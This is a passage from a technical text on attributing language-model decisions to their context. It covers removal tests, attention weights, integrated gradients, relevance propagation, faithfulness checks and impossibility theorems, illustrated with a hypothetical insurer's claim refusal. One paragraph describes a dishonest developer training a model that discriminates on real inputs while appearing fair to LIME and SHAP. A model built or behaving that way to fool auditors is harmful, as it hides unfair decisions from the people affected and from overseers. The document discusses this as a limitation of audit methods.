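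A leave-one-out score of zero can therefore mean that a text was irrelevant, that another text repeated it, or that the model already knew its content. Suppose the insurer had trained its model on thousands of old claims, and the model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.80 given only the letter and the note. P and F would still score zero, as in the original case. Removing both together distinguishes the two cases, because the probability falls to 0.30 in the original but stays at 0.80 in the variant. In the variant, someone could also ask the model, with an empty context, how many days the insurer's policies allow. A correct answer would show that the model knows the rule, but not that it used the rule to refuse this claim. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their best detector has the same limit, and they regard separating what a model knew from what it used as an open problem.

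## Scoring the context from attention weights and gradients

Removal tests can take hundreds of extra runs, whereas attention weights require almost no extra computation. The run that produced the refusal already computed a weight for every earlier token in every softmax head. Anyone with access to the model can save these weights, colour the words of the claims file by weight and show the claimant the result. Researchers presented such heat maps as explanations for years, and since 2019 they have argued about whether the maps explain anything.

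### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied a kind of model that was common before transformers. A recurrent network read a text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention step took a weighted average of those vectors to make a prediction. They argued that if the attention weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

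They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by leave-one-out and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had a tau of about 0.30 with leave-one-out and 0.37 with gradients. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were below 0.15. In a simpler network, where each word's vector contained nothing about its neighbours, the tau between attention and gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the disagreement comes from mixing words together before the attention step, which a transformer does in every layer.

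In the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and replaced its attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They found such weights for many texts. In one negative film review, for example, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. In those notes, a few words indicate the diagnosis, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

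Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, and a 179-word film review leaves a great deal of freedom in choosing them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

They first gave every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, this lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights varied a lot for the notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

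In the third test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.753 with the weights from the original model. The original weights must therefore contain information about which words matter. Finally, they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while distributing attention differently. These models succeeded with no real loss of accuracy, but the simpler network mostly performed poorly with their weights, with an F1 of 0.503 on the diabetes notes.

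Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". For a disputed decision, this concedes most of Jain and Wallace's argument. A claimant needs to know what drove one prediction of one model, but the third test shows only that attention weights are informative on average over a dataset, and the fourth shows that two models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights.

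The argument has continued with transformers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention contains errors, and that the effective part of an attention matrix does help determine the output in tasks that depend on context. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested models that generate text by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 percent. If attention measured influence, it should also have changed how well the models used earlier text. They found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and signs of harm in the three-billion-parameter version, though from only two runs.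 In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out.

These are small models, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back. They also argue, less convincingly, that how fast attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves a fact. In their own figures, attention fades most slowly in OPT-1.3B, which retrieves best, and fastest in GPT-2, which retrieves worst.

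Attention can still matter a great deal as a mechanism. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 26.8 percent on average when the answer options in a multiple-choice prompt could not attend to the preceding context. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) disabled eight carefully chosen attention heads and lowered accuracy at weighing reports by 8.2 percentage points, while disabling random heads lowered it by only 0.8 points. Cutting a connection shows whether the model needs it, and is much more informative than the size of the weight on an intact connection.

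An attention heat map also can't show which answer a text favours. The model computes its attention weights before the software picks a word, so the weights are the same whether the software picks "refuse" or "approve".

### Why weight is not contribution

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector and adds up the results, so a large weight on a tiny value contributes little. Take the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from the earlier softmax example, and let each value be a single number:

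| Position | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 22% |
| Second | 0.245 | −0.5 | −0.123 | −40% |
| Third | 0.090 | 4 | 0.360 | 118% |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.304 | 100% |

The third position has the smallest weight but contributes more than five times as much as the first. The second position's contribution has the opposite sign to the other two, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative.

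Real value vectors have many numbers, so their direction matters as well as their length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of position $j$ to an attention output $o$ as

$$c_j=w_j\times\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\times\cos(o,v_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix. The cosine is 1 if $v_j$ points the same way as the output and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions always add up to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contributions for tokens after the first, while weight and direction together explained 83 percent.

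These scores can be tested by removing the highest-scoring tokens, which means setting their values to zero, and measuring how much worse the model then predicts text. In tests on four models of seven or eight billion parameters, raw attention was the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and adding direction improved the results most.

The first token of a text is an extreme case. The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when nothing matches its query well, and much of that weight lands on the first token, which researchers therefore call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found sinks in several models that process both images and text. These sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the size of the output. Gemma-4 was an exception, and removing its sinks changed the output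 considerably. Sinks that contribute little can still be useful. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value towards zero in a Llama model, the model's predictions got steadily worse, probably because this value normally cancels out many small, irrelevant contributions.

Contribution weights correct the arithmetic within a layer, but they measure each position's share of that layer's output, not its share of the probability of "refuse". They are also assigned to positions, and earlier layers have already mixed information from other tokens into each position's vector.

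Attention rollout, a method from 2020, tries to follow information back through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in an equal share for the vector that each position carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the resulting tables together:

$$\text{rollout}=\tfrac12(W_L+I)\times\dots\times\tfrac12(W_1+I)$$

$W_l$ is the averaged attention table of layer $l$, and $I$ is the table in which every position draws only on itself. If the final position draws 0.5 from a full stop, and the full stop drew 0.8 from the word "days" one layer earlier, this route gives "days" a score of 0.40. Rollout therefore accounts for some of the mixing between positions, but it ignores the values and the feed-forward steps, counts every head equally, and gives the same scores whether the output being explained is "refuse" or "approve".

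### Learning which heads to trust

Attention heads differ a good deal in what they do. In one example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weights on the three distances, 27, 21 and 25, while two others put theirs on apparently unrelated words, so averaging all heads makes the useful head's weights harder to see.

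Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head from removal experiments:

1. Collect texts with responses from the model, and remove random parts of each text, as ContextCite does.
2. Record how each removal changes the probability of the response.
3. For every part $i$ and head $h$, add up the attention $a_{hi}$ that the response pays to that part.
4. Find coefficients $\theta_h$ for which the scores $\sum_h\theta_h a_{hi}$ best predict the effects of the removals.
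5. Use the same coefficients on new texts, with no further removals.

Suppose one head gives clause P an attention weight of 0.30 and note N a weight of 0.05, and a second head gives P 0.02 and N 0.40. Averaging the two heads ranks N first, with 0.225 against 0.16 for P. If the removal experiments give the first head a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0.1, the weighted sum ranks P first, with 0.302 against 0.09 for N.

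Training used 2,000 texts with 32 removals each, so it took about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response from Llama-3.1-8B took less than half the time of a single run. AT2 clearly beat average attention and a simple gradient method on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and did nearly as well as fitting a separate linear model to each text with many removals. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task.

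For a disputed refusal, AT2 predicts, based on other texts, what removal tests would find. It is useful for picking out twenty promising sentences from a file of five hundred, before removing those sentences and measuring the effect. Like ContextCite's linear model, it can't represent the case where either P or F alone is enough. It also needs attention weights, which hosted models don't normally supply and hybrid models have only in some layers.

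### Finding the evidence for the right answer

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, November 2026) describes a similar method whose output looks the same but whose purpose is different. The paper works with System One models, which are classifiers built from language models. Such a model receives a document, a question and a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The insurer's one-word decisions are much like this.

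Jevidence splits the document into units, which are sentences, table rows and headings. Cheng and colleagues measured the leave-one-out score of every document unit across 44,747 questions and fitted a linear formula to predict those scores from the attention each head gives the unit, both at the last position of the prompt and averaged over a few positions just before it. After training, the formula needs only the attention weights from the run that made the decision. Scoring the units this way adds 2 to 7 percent to the typical running time.

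They tested Jevidence on 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for the correct answer. The main measure was how often the highest-scoring unit matched a marked passage. Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models, even though it had learned from leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out was 33 to 36 times slower than Jevidence on the models built from Gemma, and ContextCite with 128 runs was 68 to 88 times slower. Jevidence did about as well as Locate, a function from the company Perplexity that requires marked passages for training, in less than half the time.

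Repeated evidence helps explain how the method can outperform its own training data. When removing one unit changes the prediction a lot, leave-one-out finds marked evidence about as often as Jevidence. But if the document repeats a fact, or the model already learned it in training, removing one unit barely changes the prediction, so leave-one-out has almost no signal. The relevant passage may still receive high attention, which coefficients learned from thousands of easier cases can use.

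Jevidence also found more of the marked evidence than leave-one-out did on questions that the model answered wrongly. The marked passages support the correct answer, so finding them does not explain why the model gave a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues distinguish information that influenced the prediction from information relevant to the question, and say that they want to find the latter.

Cheng and colleagues also asked models whether a proposed answer to a financial question was correct, using the true figure, a wrong figure or just the letter x as the proposed answer. Jevidence picked out nearly the same evidence each time, while the hit rate of leave-one-out fell by 60 percent or more in some cases. They count this in favour of Jevidence, which is right if the goal is to retrieve evidence. But a model can reject "x" as the answer to a calculation without using any figure in the report,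 so a leave-one-out score near zero for those figures may accurately describe what happened.

Such a tool could help an insurer catch mistakes. If the model approves a late claim and Jevidence highlights the 30-day clause, a handler will quickly see the error. But if the model refuses a claim filed on time solely because of the note N, Jevidence might well highlight the clause again, since the clause contains the evidence needed to decide the claim correctly. If the insurer then gave the claimant that highlight as the model's reason, the claimant would not learn that the note caused the refusal.

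### Integrated gradients

Unlike attention weights, gradients depend on the output being explained. For each number in a token's vector, the gradient gives the rate at which the chosen output would change if that number changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients. However, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns, gradients can be an unreliable approximation of causal effects.

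One reason is that a slope describes only tiny changes. Take $F=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 if a text is present and 0 if it is absent. $F$ is 1 if either text is present, as with the two copies of the 30-day rule. With both present, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1-x_2=0$, and so is the slope with respect to $x_2$. The gradient therefore gives both copies a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

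Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope over a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for absent input, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the two copies of the rule, the slope along the path is $1-t$, which averages 0.5, so each copy gets 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the full difference between having both copies and having neither.

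A product shows the same property. Let $F=x_1x_2$, and take the path $(2t,3t)$ from a baseline of (0, 0) to the point (2, 3). The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2=3t$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 3. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1=2t$, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. The two scores add up to 6, which is $F(2,3)-F(0,0)$. Multiplying each input by its slope at the endpoint would give 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the change in $F$.

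The baseline affects the result. If the path starts from (1, 1) instead, the scores are 2 and 3, which add up to 5 because $F$ is already 1 at the start. Text has no obvious zero to start from. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start from the vector of the token that marks the end of a text and take 20 steps to the real input. The points in between are not the vectors of any word, so the method depends partly on how the model responds to input that could never occur.

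Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With 20 steps, using the slope at the end of each, the product example gives scores of 3.15 and 3.15, which total 6.30 instead of the true 6. Comparing the two totals is a simple way to check whether the steps are small enough. Even if the total is correct, the method may still have divided it badly. Proofs also show limits on what integrated gradients can establish about changed inputs.

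For the insurer, a sensible target is the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve", which matches the question the claimant is probably asking. If the target were the probability $p$ instead, a confident model would give tiny gradients even to the texts that made it confident. With only two possible words, the slope of $p$ with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

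### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the same kind of target but needs no path. It treats the output as an amount to share out, and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. For a transformer, the steps are roughly these:

1. Run the model, save the activations and choose an output. In the insurance case, this could be the lead of 1.39 that "refuse" has in logits.
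2. At each multiplication by a learned matrix, divide the relevance of every result among its inputs in proportion to what each one added.
3. Where a layer adds its output to its input, divide the relevance between the two in the same way.
4. At the attention step, divide the relevance among positions in proportion to weight times value. Then decide how much of each share belongs to the weight and how much to the value.
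5. Pass the weight's part back through the softmax to the queries and keys, using a linear approximation.
6. Where the model rescales a vector, treat the scaling factor as fixed and pass the relevance through.
7. At the first layer, add up the relevance of all the numbers in each token's vector, then of all the tokens in each context unit.

The rule for the matrix steps is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kw_{kj}}\,R_j$$

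where $x_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ is the learned number that connects it to result $j$, and $R$ is relevance. If a result of 8 came from inputs that added 2 and 6, and its relevance is 0.4, the inputs get 0.1 and 0.3. The rule becomes unstable when large amounts cancel. If a result of 1 came from 5 and −4, the inputs get 5 times and −4 times its relevance. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to limit this, and some versions suppress negative relevance altogether.

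Step 4 requires choosing how to divide relevance between the attention weight and the value. One rule gives half to each, which in the product example means 3 and 3, the same as integrated gradients from zero. Another rule treats attention weights as fixed and gives the value all 6. Under that rule, a text gets no credit for directing attention to another text. An instruction in the system prompt to check every deadline might therefore get little relevance, even if it was the reason the model attended to the 30-day clause.

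The procedure takes about one run and one backward pass, far less computation than removing hundreds of sentences one at a time. It can also score learned features inside the model. But the final scores depend on the rules in steps 4 to 6, so an insurer that reports the scores should name those rules as well as the method.

### Answers that follow generated reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, scoring only the direct effect of the original texts can miss most of their influence. Walker and Ewetz's CAGE addresses this by also tracing where each generated sentence came from.

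CAGE works with almost any of the scoring methods above, or with removal. It scores every generated sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each set of scores by its total to get shares that add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies the shares along each route from the answer back to the original texts and adds up the products.

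Suppose an answer draws 0.1 of its support from text A, 0.1 from text B and 0.8 from a thought the model wrote on the way. The thought draws 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. The totals are

$$A:\;0.1+0.8\times0.9=0.82\qquad B:\;0.1+0.8\times0.1=0.18$$

Direct effects alone would make A and B seem equally important. For longer reasoning, the totals over all routes are $W(I-W)^{-1}$, where $W$ is the table of all the shares and $I$ is the table in which every sentence draws only on itself.

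Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved on direct scoring in all 80 comparisons in the main text, by an average of 16 percent for mathematics problems and 11 percent for two other datasets. The choice of scoring method made at least as much difference. For Llama 3 8B on questions that require several facts, integrated gradients with CAGE scored 0.412, where lower is better, while simple removal scored 0.341 without CAGE and 0.307 with it. Because the test also removes sentences, it probably favors removal methods.

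Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's computation, and its simplifications could matter in a dispute. Setting negative scores to zero hides text that counted against the answer. If the claimant's hospital letter made refusal less likely, CAGE would give it no share, although she would surely want to know that it had helped. CAGE also assigns shares only to the context, so if the thought came mostly from in-weight knowledge, CAGE would still divide all of the thought's influence between A and B. Finally, a share of 0.82 does not mean that removing A would lower the probability by 0.82.

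The method also requires the full reasoning text, so an insurer whose provider returns only a summary can't calculate the 0.9 and 0.1 behind the thought.

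## How far attribution scores can be trusted

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and the other methods rank the three texts in the insurance case differently, and there is no known correct ranking to compare them with. Researchers therefore judge scores by how well they predict the model's behavior. They usually delete the highest-scored parts of the input and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

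### The deletion check

The software deletes units cumulatively, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and reruns the model after each deletion. A good ranking should make the probability fall early, so a lower average probability across the runs is better. Leave-one-out ranks N first and ties P with F. Averaging only each text's largest contributions, as TracLLM does, ranks P and F ahead of N.

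| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, P, F | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| P, F, N | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The two rankings have identical averages, but removing texts in the order of the second ranking reverses the model's refusal of the claim after two texts, while the order of the first requires removing all three.

More generally, deleting words produces text unlike the model's usual input. The probability may fall because the input has become strange, regardless of what the deleted words contributed. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that unnatural text can make a model give no answer at all. One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with parts missing, but the check would then apply to a different model from the one that refused the claim.

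*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the model as it is and compares each explanation with random selections of the same number of tokens. It keeps the top 20 percent of tokens by score and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other examples. In the paper's illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve 0.22 of that difference, or 79 percent, and beat 92 percent of random selections. When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the two words preserve 39 percent and beat 68 percent of random selections.

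The gap between deletion and replacement results can be much larger. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with up to eight billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores beat random choices 86.4 percent of the time with deletion but only 42.6 percent with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher figure, 91.8 percent against 71.3 percent with deletion. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task, both figures were about 77 percent, and that agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

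In 18 of 56 settings with deletion, the scores did worse than random. Most of these were gradient scores, which often ranked words like "a" highest. The ordinary check, which has no random comparison, can miss this. In a separate test, Basu and Chakraborty scored steps of written reasoning in larger models, and the ordinary check gave a different result from theirs in 53 of 120 settings. In 49 of the 53, the scores passed the ordinary check but not the comparison with random steps. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an ordinary score of 0.95 because removing almost any steps would have ruined the answer, but its top-ranked steps beat random ones only 19 percent of the time.

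A dishonest developer can also exploit attribution methods that rely on unnatural inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME, which fits a linear model to altered copies of an input, and on SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The developer trains a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the altered ones that these methods generate. A deletion check that uses similar inputs might well miss the discrimination too.

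### Why deletion favours its own

The check also has a bias towards methods that are themselves built on deletion. A common measure called infidelity shows this most clearly. It compares the drop that the scores $\phi_i$ predict for deleting a set of texts $D$ with the drop that actually occurs, and averages the squared error over many deletions:

$$\Big(\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i-\big[p(A)-p(A\setminus D)\big]\Big)^2$$

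Sarpong and Commey explain that when infidelity is measured with random deletions, the scores that minimize it are a least-squares fit to those deletions. A method that fits a linear model to random deletions, such as ContextCite, therefore has a large advantage in any comparison scored this way.

In the insurance case there are seven ways to delete one or more of the three texts. Averaged over all seven, the squared error is 0.053 for leave-one-out, 0.020 for Shapley values and 0.016 for the least-squares fit. Although the least-squares fit has the lowest error, it gives the note and the two copies of the rule the same score, 0.169. It therefore predicts that deleting P alone would lower the probability by 0.169, when it would not lower it at all. Replacements, or at least deletions that were not used in the fit, would test a fitted method more fairly.

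### Controlling how much text remains

Another bias comes from the size of the scores. Some checks treat each score as the probability of keeping a word, and replace the vectors of the dropped words with zeros. A method that gives every word a high score then keeps more of the text, so the model's output stays closer to the original.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured the effect on film reviews with a Llama model. On average, 80 words were kept with random scores, compared with 18 to 21 with integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods. On the original test of whether the kept words were sufficient, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089. Random scores beat nearly every real method on this test, so it was clearly measuring something other than attribution quality.

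Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, for example, keep 1.07 of three words on average. With $\alpha=0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which keep 1.5 words on average and leave the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the areas under the resulting curves.

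Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with five datasets. Every method beat random scores on average at finding sufficient words, but none clearly led. Results were much weaker for comprehensiveness, which is tested by removing the high-scored words. On one model, their method, Grad-ELLM, averaged 0.919 against 0.779 for random scores, while raw attention and two other methods did slightly worse than random. On the other model, the best method averaged 0.520 against 0.499 for random scores.

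Even the lead of 0.919 depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and raw attention 0.57. Huang and Chan report that the methods beat random scores only when more than about half the words remain. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, these results are a poor basis for showing a claimant the five highest-scored words as the reason for a refusal.

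### What a score cannot tell you

Better checks would not solve a problem that is built into some of the scores. Take a model with a single number as its input, $F(x)=\min(x,1)$, which rises until $x$ is 1 and then stays flat. The actual input is 5 and the baseline is 0. On the path between them, the slope is 1 for the first fifth and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.2. Integrated gradients multiplies this by the distance of 5 and gives a score of 1. SHAP also gives 1, because the only feature must receive the whole difference between $F(5)$ and $F(0)$. Yet small changes to $x$ do nothing. Two other functions get the same score and behave quite differently near 5:

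| Function | Score at 5 | Output at 4.5 | Output at 5 | Output at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x/5$ | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $\min(x,6-x)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, if the model refuses every claim reported after day 30, a claimant's reporting date could have a large score compared with a baseline of day 0, even though reporting on day 34 instead of day 35 would change nothing.

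*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone.

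The theorem has two further conditions:

- the feature can vary over an interval around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about;
- the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any of the ways in question near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can be.

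Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", using only the scores. Call the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour specificity and the chance of correctly recognising the second sensitivity, each for the least favourable model. Then, for any rule the user might apply to the scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

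A coin flip recognises falling outputs half the time and rising outputs half the time. If a rule recognises falling outputs 90 percent of the time even in the worst case, it can't be guaranteed to recognise rising ones more than 10 percent of the time. As in the table above, the proof constructs models that get the same score but differ in exactly the way the user cares about.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies that near-zero values alone can't justify that conclusion.

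### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the worst case, so attribution scores might still work well on models produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three of images. They used the scores to judge which direction to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The experiments included no language models.

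The scores can be correct even where the theorem applies. A score of 1 correctly describes the difference between 5 and the baseline of 0, and some questions are about that difference. The theorem does not cover gradients, which reliably show whether a sufficiently small change affects the output. Bilodeau and colleagues write that their proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. That includes a reporting date but not a clause that is either present or absent. Shapley values can still mislead for such clauses, as the equal scores for P, F and N do in the insurance case.

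Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a positive result, which is to ask the model the question directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Trying $n$ random values never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

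With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs detect the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

Nobody has a useful value of $L$ for a language model, where one changed word can reverse an answer, so the insurer can't rely on this guarantee. But it can determine how the reporting date affects this claim by running the model 35 times, once for each date from day 1 to day 35, provided everything else in the file stays the same.

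### Stable scores and useful advice

People who receive explanations often want advice on what to change, and expect similar cases to get similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no single attribution method can always satisfy both demands. The paper calls a method recourse sensitive if its scores point to a limited change that would improve the decision, and robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores.

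The conflict arises, for example, with a lender that approves loans of up to 10,000 euros and of at least 20,000, but refuses everything in between. The score for the amount should be negative for an applicant who asked for 14,000, because she should ask for less, and positive for one who asked for 16,000, because she should ask for more. If the score changes smoothly between these amounts, it must be zero somewhere, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though changing the amount by a few thousand euros in one direction or the other would get her a loan. If the score jumps instead, two almost identical applicants get opposite advice.

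Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their result also applies to counterfactual explanations that describe a single change to the input. One possible solution is to return a set of explanations, which here could be "ask for 5,000 less or 5,000 more". A short list of changes that would each have worked is probably also more useful to a refused claimant than one stable score.

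### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often agree on very little, so if no method is reliable alone, running several and trusting what they agree on may not help much. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

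Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several kinds of model. Their text model was a recurrent network that sorted news by topic. On this model, most pairs of methods put less than 10 percent of their top 11 words in the same position. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

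*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) found more disagreement on a transformer than on a recurrent network. Between methods that do not use attention, Kendall's tau averaged 0.43 on the recurrent network but only 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer. On film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, had a tau of 0.87 with the recurrent network and 0.05 with DistilBERT. Close agreement between two methods on one model therefore does not show that they are interchangeable on another.

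Both comparisons used models far smaller than today's, but disagreement is still common. One reason to expect it in large language models is that integrated gradients concentrates its scores on the first few tokens, because its path passes through unnatural inputs (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026). In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The system passed only the top four features to a language model, which wrote the explanation, so applicants could have read a different explanation of the same credit model if the system had used the other method.

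The same attribution method can also rank words differently after a small change to the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports adding slight noise to the attention weights of ten copies of DistilBERT. The rankings of words in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.64 between copies, and 88 percent of neighbouring word pairs swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. After ordinary fine-tuning, which changed the weights much less, 14.5 percent of pairs did so. If an insurer uses a slightly updated model in January to explain a refusal from October, it may therefore get a different ranking even if the decision is the same.

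Neely and colleagues warn against treating agreement as a measure of quality. Several rankings may be equally faithful summaries of a complicated computation, and two methods can agree because they share a flaw. SHAP and integrated gradients agreed perfectly on $\min(x,1)$, and neither revealed that the function was flat. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from scores, even when all the scores match. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they cite it as proof that methods must disagree.

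Sarpong and Commey offer a more useful procedure for investigating a disagreement between two attribution methods. They would first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then compare what each treats as absent and what baseline it uses, and finally measure the approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as real disagreement.

### What a reported score must state

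Sarpong and Commey turn these lessons into a ten-item checklist, published in July 2026 as a proposal and not an agreed standard. Here it is filled in for the insurer's leave-one-out scores of 0 for P, 0 for F and 0.25 for N:

| What to report | Insurance case |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Claims model 3.1, hash 9c41; probability of "refuse" for record 4172 |
| Units and display | Three whole texts; signed scores, not rescaled |
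| Baseline | The same file without the text being scored |
| Meaning of "absent" | Text deleted, with nothing in its place |
| Path or combinations tested | Each text deleted alone from the full file |
| Mathematical guarantees | Scores need not add up; they total 0.25 of a difference of 0.60 |
| Approximation and randomness | Exact calculation from four runs; no sampling |
| Sanity check | Not done |
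| Faithfulness and stability | Scores predict no drop from deleting P and F together, but the drop is 0.50; stability not tested |
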